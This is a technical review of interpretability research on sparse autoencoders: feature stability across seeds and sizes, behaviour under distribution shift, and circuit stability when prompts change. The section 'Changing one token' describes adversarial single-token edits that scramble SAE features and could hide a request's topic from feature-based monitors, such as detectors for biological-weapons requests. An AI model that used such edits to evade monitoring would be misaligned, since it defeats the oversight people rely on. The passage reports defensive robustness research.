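Training dozens of SAEs to identify the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which features are stable from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each sparsity level. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256.

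Most features in the last case were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% recurred. The SAE also no longer compressed the activations at that setting. Encoding an activation with 256 active features takes 5,120 bits, at 13 bits to identify each feature and 7 for its strength, whereas the raw activation of 512 numbers takes 3,584 bits at 7 bits each.

To predict which features are stable, Lim and colleagues calculated six statistics for each feature, such as how often it is active and how much the reconstruction worsens without it, and fitted a simple classifier to them. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 82%, was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten closest neighbours in the same dictionary.

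The same classifier worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 77%, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range. Without rescaling it scored 41%, which is worse than guessing. Fitting the classifier still requires several seeds.

They had expected the opposite result, because it seems that every run must find an isolated direction, while different runs could learn different directions in a crowded region. Crowding could also raise the score for a trivial reason. In the circle with 18 features, every feature has a close neighbour in the other run, whether or not the two are the same feature.

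Lim and colleagues compared how matched features activated on individual tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, while for the second-closest candidate it was 0.03 or less. Matched pairs had a correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. So the same features do seem to return, even in crowded regions. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run has to cover in detail. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. All their runs received the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

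### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can be active on the same inputs and still affect the later layers differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature, recorded the change in the model's output, and then did the same with the feature's one-to-one match from another seed. The error is

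Σ |second change − first change|² / Σ |first change|²,

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if this is at most 0.25. If the second change has the right direction but half the size, for example, the pair just passes.

| Model and layer | Features active per token | All pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 of 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
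| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 of 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 76 of 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

Each row covers 2,560 pairs. "Both cosines" means the cosines of the decoder directions and of the encoder weights. No pair with either cosine below 0.7 passed. No match with an SAE that had frozen random directions passed, and no trained pair passed after Li shuffled the partners. Many matched features therefore share a real effect, but a substantial minority of the pairs that most studies would call the same feature do not.

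The reason is visible in a formula for the corresponding error at the layer where the SAE sits:

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' strengths agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so it stays below 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. If ρ is 0.9, c has to be at least 0.96. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has an error above 0.25 even if both features are always active together in the same proportions.

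A check at this layer predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs without running the later layers, so researchers could add it to seed comparisons with little extra computation. Li studied ReLU SAEs on image models, so the percentages may not apply to language models, but the arithmetic of the 0.7 threshold still does.

The sparsest SAEs in the table also have the most transferable features. At 7 bits per strength, the message for layer 6 of DINOv2 takes about 10,800 bits, twice the 5,376 bits of the raw activation, while the message for layer 11 takes about 1,400 bits. The rows differ in other ways too, but the pattern agrees with Lim and colleagues' results on Pythia, where recurrence fell sharply once the SAE stopped compressing.

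### More data

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. On reconstruction, even the smallest budget came close to the reference. The features did not, as these results for Gemma-2-2B show:

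| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A feature has the "same partner" when the encoder and decoder pairings both match it to the same feature in the reference. It is "shared" if both cosines also exceed 0.7. Many features thus have a recognisable counterpart early on, but the match can be poor. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the short run responds to medical topics, while its partner responds to mathematical expressions and code.

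These figures may overstate how well features recur. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the two runs had started from different random weights. There is also no comparison between two references trained on 500 million tokens each, so it is unclear how high the shares could rise.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, a smaller sample leads to the same features as the full set. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

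### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAE features are not canonical units, because the features change with dictionary size and another SAE can split them into more specific ones. If so, the parts a model appears to have would depend on the dictionary size chosen.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs learn some features similar to those of smaller SAEs and some entirely new ones. Dictionaries that combined features from several sizes performed better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of features, but they usually had more features active per token, so their messages would be longer.

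Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case for stability. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes.

Their explanation assumes that the vectors are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold all these features approximately recovers the most common ones, and a larger SAE adds less common ones. An SAE that invented its own features would be like someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the combination. That saves a word each day, but describing a tree on its own then takes the combined word plus another that means "without the pavement".

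The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered every level best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some general features became harder to find at medium sizes and then returned at larger ones. If that holds widely, larger dictionaries will close some of the holes that absorption leaves in general features.

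Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of features were shared between pairs. With a PCA baseline, most pairs shared no directions and none shared more than 15%. Under the codebook formula, covering all five collections would take the length of about 2.6 dictionaries if s is 59% and 4.0 if s is 26%, compared with 5 if no features were shared.

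Results for token activations are less consistent. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed below 5% in all three layers they tested. Larger dictionaries are therefore not consistently more or less stable.

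### What stability costs

The simplest remedy is to choose a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
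| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once. BatchTopK was practically identical to TopK.

At 21 bits per active feature, as before, the table's ReLU SAE with 91 active features needs 1,911 bits per message, against 672 for the TopK SAE with 32. The ReLU SAE is more stable, but its messages are nearly three times as long and it explains slightly less variance. JumpReLU offers a much better tradeoff between stability and message length. At 90.2% of the variance, it has a third as many unstable features as TopK, and its messages are only 16% longer. HierarchicalTopK falls in between. Its messages are a third longer than TopK's because it uses 64 features to explain slightly less variance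 than TopK does with 48.

Another remedy is to penalise large weights during training. In Jedryszek and Crook (2026), *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this raised the share of live features that three seeds had in common from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M. But the penalty also left about 90% of the features inactive. With 40 active per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 remained live. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than their share did, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

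The match rate without the penalty was also unusually low. Counting only decoder directions, under 10% of features matched, compared with about 50% when the penalty was added. Lim and colleagues got 64% on the same layer of the same model without such a penalty, using a dictionary half the size. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't compare their result with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features. If they are right, training a smaller dictionary would be a more direct solution.

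The penalised SAEs also often ranked among the best on a set of benchmarks that includes how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction. Adding the direction of one of their features to the activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13% of trials instead of 6%. But those trials excluded features without a valid description, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE.

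Fel and colleagues' *archetypal* SAEs tie each feature to points derived from the training data, so the random seed has less influence on the features. They developed the method on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from it on text. Li cites work that traces the stability of these SAEs to their initialization and to how researchers score them. If every run starts from nearly the same directions, agreement between the trained features is weaker evidence that training reliably finds them.

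Wang and colleagues ordered the features and required the first few to reconstruct the activation reasonably well alone, then the first few dozen, and so on. This removes some of the freedom to exchange features and improved consistency in their tests. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in low-variance directions, which also reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

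Pooling features from several runs avoids this loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The automatic descriptions of its features scored higher (0.85 instead of 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change what a classifier can detect. An SAE built from the features that recurred least did worse than a randomly initialised one with the same amount of training.

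Selecting recurring features guarantees that the dictionary starts out stable, so how it changes during further training is more informative. Some features drifted towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction, which would explain why a single run learns them. Pooling does not lengthen the final description, but it requires training all the source SAEs first.

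### Artefacts or an arbitrary basis

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. On this view, a feature that appears in only one run is a product of that run. Gerasimov and colleagues propose a milder explanation for many such features, in which SAEs from different runs represent the same part of the activation space with different directions, as in the example with four features.

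In one study, the unstable features of one training run occupied much the same space as those of another. The main directions spanning the unstable features from one run captured those from the other almost as well as the other run's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked nearly as well in other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that are right with the share of unstable features it finds, was about 0.7, compared with below 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

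However, this shared space is large. Gerasimov and colleagues measure its *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which the features spread. Unstable features spread over about 450 to 500 directions (59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions), compared with about 620 for stable ones. Knowing only that two runs have features in the same 450 dimensions, we can infer almost nothing about the individual features.

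The researchers also built a small artificial example to show that a shared space can cause instability. Of its 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that result, because four directions spaced 90 degrees apart are enough to give every direction in the plane a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at least one of them. Either the SAEs learned fewer than four directions in the plane, or they learned directions that pointed partly out of it and mixed in other features. The second would be closer to an artefact than to a harmless change of basis.

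When a feature had no good match in the other SAE, Li tried to reproduce the effect of removing it by removing a weighted combination of all the other SAE's features. This worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 unmatched pairs in any setting. It could also fail if the two SAEs differed only by a change of basis. In the four-feature example, each new feature contains part of every old one, so turning down a new feature to weaken one old feature also weakens the other three. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same space even though only one of them lets a researcher remove a particular concept.

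Peng and colleagues help to locate the disagreement by proving that if every vector is an exact sum of at most K atomic features, and the atoms occur in enough different combinations, then no other dictionary can represent the vectors with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features on some inputs. The proof also requires that no small group of atoms can cancel out. Any three directions in a plane can, so the theorem does not cover the kind of case that Gerasimov and colleagues constructed. Most of a model's features could be unique while others, crowded into too few dimensions, have no single correct description.

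The theory also suggests another reason for instability. If a model has far more rare features than the dictionary has room for, each run may pick up a different selection of them, and the unstable features would be neither artefacts nor arbitrary. This fits the low frequency of unstable features and the well-described ones that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run. A larger dictionary should then have fewer unstable features, as in layer 4 of GPT-2. The jump from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M goes the other way, so a shortage of room can't be the only cause.

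## Features on unfamiliar inputs

In the GPT-2 example, the SAE would lose its advantage in bits if the share of variance it misses rose from 7% to about 14% on unfamiliar text. Experiments that actually changed the inputs have found little harm in some cases and a lot in others.

On unfamiliar inputs, researchers can measure the variance that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to explain, the number of active features (L0), and the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. A feature may also stop tracking the concept in its label, even if none of these measurements changes.

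### When the saving disappears

The following estimate extends the earlier arithmetic for GPT-2 and is not a published measurement. At 7% error, Bloom's SAE takes 1,102 bits per token with the features sent as a set, against at most 1,473 for an ideal code without a dictionary. Suppose the SAE misses a share f of the variance on new text, still with 65 active features. Bringing the error back down to 7% takes up to

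384 × log₂(f / 0.07) bits.

| Variance missed (f) | Correction | Total with the SAE | Compared with 1,473 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0 | 1,102 | 371 fewer |
| 10% | 198 | 1,300 | 173 fewer |
| 14% | 384 | 1,486 | 13 more |
| 30% | 806 | 1,908 | 435 more |
| 100% | 1,473 | 2,575 | 1,102 more |

At 100%, the correction is as long as the code without a dictionary, so the SAE's message is wasted. If the sender lists the features in order, the margin starts at only 68 bits and disappears at about 8%. The correction takes fewer bits if the error lies mostly in a few directions, but the code without a dictionary also gets shorter if the activations lie mostly in a few directions.

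L0 may change too, because ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can activate more features on unfamiliar text. An increase in L0 from 65 to about 89 would eliminate the margin even if the error stayed at 7%.

A sender can add one bit per token to mark whether the message uses the dictionary. A badly fitting dictionary then adds almost nothing to the length of the messages, but it also explains nothing about the tokens encoded without it.

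### Newer web pages, filings and misleading prompts

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, then tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after each model's training data ended, company financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods.

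The researchers offer a geometric explanation for why a dictionary might fail. A model's activations are largest along certain directions, which differ between kinds of text. The researchers compared the 64 strongest directions in the activations with the 64 main directions of the dictionary. For GPT-2's transcoder, the overlap was 73% on the training text, 70% on newer web pages, 25% on filings and 22% on HaluEval.

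To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 top-ranked features and divided the resulting drop in the target token's logit by the change from removing every feature. A score of 1 means that the 32 features account for the whole effect. Scores can exceed 1 because some of the remaining features may work against the token. These are the scores for three of the dictionaries, before and after the adaptation described below:

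| Dictionary | Held-out training text | Newer web pages | Filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| The same, adapted | 1.109 | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |
| Pythia transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| The same, adapted | 0.820 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |
| Pythia SAE | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |
| The same, adapted | 1.508 | 1.677 | 1.946 | 1.885 |

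These scores don't support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations generally do not stay faithful under such shifts. Without adaptation, only the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval clearly scores lower than it does on training text. Most of the other scores are higher on the unfamiliar text. The prompts differ, so scores on different texts may not be comparable, but in that case they can't establish a decline either.

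The adaptation, called the *geometry-adaptive explainer*, first rotates the dictionary's main directions onto those of the new text. It then usually adjusts the feature directions to reconstruct the new activations better. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths. The method needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes half a second for GPT-2.

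Adaptation recovers about four fifths of the score that the GPT-2 transcoder loses on HaluEval relative to training text, and it cuts the change in the model's loss from 0.047 to 0.001. However, adaptation also improves the score on held-out training text, so some of the gain is general improvement rather than recovery from the shift in inputs. With a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the score on HaluEval rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

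The geometric explanation is also weaker than the results make it appear. A dictionary of 24,576 features can represent far more than 64 directions, and GPT-2's SAE has an overlap of only 26% even on its own training text. On the GPT-2 transcoder, rotation alone completely closed the gap on HaluEval but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.74 to 0.44, while adjusting the features without first rotating them raised it to 0.85. For GPT-2's SAE, however, rotation alone, over 512 directions, improved the score on all three kinds of text.

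Changing a feature's direction could also make its label wrong. Lim and colleagues used the original dictionary to choose features related to nationalities, first names and professions, then measured how much each feature contributed to words of that type. After adaptation, the contribution kept its sign in 93% to 96% of cases. This is reassuring, though the test covered only three features of each type.

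### A dictionary for each domain

For GPT-2, each separate dictionary for a new kind of text would add 151 million bits, at 8 bits per number. Adapting the old dictionary takes roughly a tenth as many bits, because only the activations used to adapt it need to be sent. The receiver can repeat the calculation from those activations and the old dictionary. SAEBoost instead keeps the old dictionary unchanged and trains a second one on the old dictionary's errors in the new domain.

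Training a new dictionary on unfamiliar text doesn't always give better results. Lim and colleagues retrained GPT-2's transcoder from scratch on each kind of text. This reduced the change in loss from 0.020 to 0.0015 on filings, but on HaluEval it increased the change from 0.047 to 0.276 and lowered the faithfulness score from 0.737 to 0.528.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for separate dictionaries. It uses SAEs to improve CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. For each image, the method strengthens the active features and adds the resulting change to CLIP's vector for the image, which is a form of *steering*. With a separate SAE trained for each of nine image collections, the method raised accuracy on all nine.

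A shared SAE trained on three of the nine collections improved accuracy on five and reduced it on four. On photographs of aircraft, the collection's own SAE raised accuracy from 24.9% to 27.7%, while the shared one lowered it to 18.6%.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

Someone using a fixed dictionary would like to know when to stop trusting it. Reconstruction error is an obvious signal, because anyone who has the activation and the SAE can calculate it without labels. For the steering method, Chatzoudis and colleagues show why the error should matter. If x is the image's vector, b is roughly the average vector and ε is the SAE's error, steering adds

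α(x − b) + αε,

where α sets the strength. The first part moves the image away from the average, which emphasises what is distinctive about it. The second part is unwanted, and its length relative to the first is about √FVU.

With the shared SAE, the FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday things, and accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the FVU was 0.44 and accuracy rose by 3.1 points. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the FVU was 1.93, so the unwanted part was longer than the intended one, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. CUB-200 made up less than 4% of the shared SAE's training images. A dictionary can therefore fail on data that was rare in its training set, not only on new data.

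The researchers then skipped steering for any image whose FVU exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 95% of the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet fell below it. These are the accuracies on the six collections that the shared SAE had not seen:

| Images | No steering | Steering every image | Steering below the threshold | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0% |
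| Scenes (SUN) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.80% | 0.5% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.39% | 63% |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 78.53% | 79.72% | 78.52% | 5.5% |
| Flowers | 63.70% | 64.11% | 63.72% | 1.3% |
| Food | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.71% | 0.02% |

The threshold prevented the damage on aircraft and scenes, the two serious cases. But it also gave up nearly all the gains that steering would have brought on objects, flowers and food despite their high error. EuroSAT was the only collection where it left steering on for most images, and steering did harm there. A stricter threshold, which 90% of the training images met, worsened the EuroSAT result to 30.39%. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable sign that an image is unfamiliar, but a poor guide to whether using the features will help.

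The features that an input activates in a dictionary can also indicate that the input is unfamiliar. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers. For each new image, they compared the active features with the average pattern for the class the classifier chose. A poor match suggests that the image is unlike the training data (ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs).

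With a transformer-based classifier, this score ranked a familiar image as more familiar than a handwritten digit 98.6% of the time. The average across eight kinds of unfamiliar image was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. The figure was only 72.6% for SSB-Hard, whose subjects resemble those in ImageNet, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 84% of SSB-Hard images. With ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, the figure for SSB-Hard fell to 64.3%, while a method that uses only the classifier's largest output reached 72.5%. Both warnings are therefore least useful for subtle shifts, which a person would also find hardest to notice.

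### Whether a feature still tracks its concept

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features for *answerability* (whether a question can be answered from the information given) still work on new kinds of question. They searched Gemma 2 SAEs with about 131,000 features for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They then applied the same features to four other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use the whole activation.

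On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if it contains an unknown variable, and a few matched the probe on another set of questions about passages. The features did badly on yes/no questions. On questions about celebrities, the probe did badly and some features did considerably better.

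In an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for equations, celebrities and yes/no questions, but selecting features on SQuAD had not found them. Combining several of the SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. So "answerable" is too broad a label for a feature tested only on SQuAD. An accurate description would be longer, because it would need several features and a note on the kinds of question each one covers.

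Heindrich and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who used SAE features to detect requests about biological weapons. The features transferred well to other languages in some settings, but even a difference in format between the training texts could reduce performance. Detecting such requests depends largely on vocabulary, so good results may not carry over to more abstract concepts.

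To test labels more directly, Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each feature from the images that activated it most, then judge whether the labels of the most active features fitted new images. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. One likely reason is that a TopK SAE has to activate a fixed number of features even when none suits the image. But some mismatches may come from the classifier. If it misclassifies an unfamiliar animal as a dog, an active "dog" feature correctly describes the classifier's state even though the label doesn't fit the picture.

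### Sketches and paintings

The main evidence in the other direction comes from Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either a vision model's original vectors or the SAE features for those vectors. They then tested both classifiers on other images of the same kinds of object. Each entry gives the SAE classifier's accuracy minus that of the original vectors, in percentage points:

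| Vision model | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues report that SAE features do better than the original vectors on unfamiliar images, but this is true in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. They attribute ResNet's poor results to its training only on ImageNet, which would give the SAE less general vectors. That would not explain the large loss on artworks for DINOv2.

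The DINOv2 classifier's gains don't contradict the results on answerability, because the tests differ. The classifier could combine 12,288 features and learned to weigh them from 1.2 million labelled images, whereas Heindrich and colleagues mostly tested single features chosen with 2,000 examples. A classifier can work well even if many features have misleading labels. It can also work if the SAE misses much of the variance, since naming an object takes only a little of the information in the vector. The SAE's extra width probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because removing the sparsity penalty made the results about the same as with the original vectors.

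*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports less favourable results for SAE features. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, a linear classifier on the original vectors had an F1 score of 0.998 on the data used to fit it. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The classifier used more label information, so the comparison is unequal. The paper also notes that a feature can correctly ignore unrelated images and still detect only part of its concept.

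### Changing one token

Small changes to familiar inputs can also alter the features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes to a sentence that would disrupt its SAE features. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and either replaced one token or added one at the end. Some searches tried to change as many active features as possible, while others tried to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text or to switch a particular feature on or off.

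Li and colleagues report that the attacks worked in most settings without notably changing the language model's own activations. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the number of active features that a sentence shared with an unrelated one. This is a problem for monitoring a model through its features, because a user could choose wording that hides what a request is about.

One reason features might be unstable on unfamiliar inputs is that many features in a dictionary point in nearly the same direction. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.95, either can reproduce about 90% of the other's squared length, so a slight shift in the activation could switch one off and the other on. A reader would then see a different label, but the description would stay about as long and the switch would be hard to detect from the reconstruction error.

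The researchers assume that changing one token changes a sentence's meaning only slightly, but adding "not" can reverse the meaning, and a good feature should then respond. They also compare activations, which is not quite the same as checking whether the model gives the same answer. Searching for the most disruptive token also doesn't show how often ordinary rewording has the same effect.

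## Circuits when the prompts change

When researchers repeat a circuit search with different prompts for the same task, they often get different edges. But in the most thorough experiment so far, a circuit found on one set of prompts usually worked almost as well on another. Comparing edges alone is therefore a poor way to judge how many descriptions a task needs.

### Same edges or same job

The test is to find one circuit from each of two sets of prompts and compare them. The usual measure of structural agreement is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

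J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 7, they have 13 different edges in total, so J = 7/13 = 0.54. The index is lower than the share of edges in common, which is 70% here. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share 89% of their edges.

To compare what two circuits do, researchers run each one on the other's prompts while ablating the rest of the model. If accuracy barely changes, each circuit can perform the other's task.

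Two circuits can do the same job with different edges because networks often have backup mechanisms. Suppose either of two attention heads can copy a name to the end of a sentence. A search that removes edges one at a time can drop the first head with little effect because the second still copies the name. It then has to keep the second. On slightly different prompts, the search may drop the second head and keep the first. The two circuits then share no copying edges, although the network works the same way on both sets of prompts.

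### Resampled and reworded prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much that estimate varies. They studied GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI (choosing the right name), subject-verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. Their main search method estimates each edge's effect from gradients, averages the estimates over all prompts and selects edges with high scores.

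In GPT-2, the exact effect of ablating an edge varies between prompts for the same task, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. When the effect is estimated with a fast gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean.

An invented example shows how this can change a circuit. Two edges have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.095, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 prompts puts the edges in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Halving the standard deviations lowers this to 23%. If the circuit can include only one of the edges, which one it includes depends partly on chance.

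The researchers then repeated the whole search on three kinds of altered data. *Bootstrap resampling* draws prompts at random from the original set, so some appear several times and others not at all. The other two kinds were new prompts for the same task and paraphrases. These are the average Jaccard indices between circuits:

| Model and task | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
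| GPT-2, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The paper's overall averages are 0.56 for resampling, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrasing. For the five combinations that had all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between resampling and paraphrasing is wider than in the published averages.

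Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. This plausibly explains the paraphrasing result, since paraphrasing can change the wording of each prompt but keep the same mix of cases. It doesn't explain the result for new prompts, because a fresh sample should vary about as much as a resampled one of the same size. Llama's IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test but only 15% in the test with new prompts. The two tests therefore probably differed in something besides how the prompts were sampled.

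The paper also reports that larger models have less stable circuits. The evidence is thin because the paper compares GPT-2 with only two versions of one larger model from a different family. GPT-2's perfect score on the agreement task comes from a circuit with a single edge. Llama's circuits for that task give a different output from the full model on at least 74% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how Llama does the task.

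Changing the search method could alter the circuit more than changing the prompts. In 330 searches on GPT-2's Greater-Than task, with different data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and just 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The searches therefore selected edges from the same small part of the network, but differed in which of those edges they kept. The researchers tentatively suggest a standard of an average Jaccard index above 0.8 under resampling. Only the one-edge circuit in the table meets it.

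### Common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits by function as well as by edges. Their main task is copying. Five random words appear near the start of a prompt, followed by a sixth. After ten unrelated words, the first five appear again, and the model has to predict the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, with three sets of prompts for each. Running ACDC on five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

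| Pythia model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands share only about 54% of their edges. But two circuits from the same band share about 56%, so most of the difference comes from repeating the search with another set of prompts. Word frequency has a small, statistically reliable effect on which edges the search selects, but little effect on what the circuits can do. Average accuracy falls by no more than about three percentage points when a circuit is applied to prompts from other bands.

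An experiment that doesn't use the circuits supports this. The researchers ran the full model on one prompt but replaced its internal state at the last position with the state from a second prompt in another band. In models with at least 160 million weights, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band gave nearly the same result.

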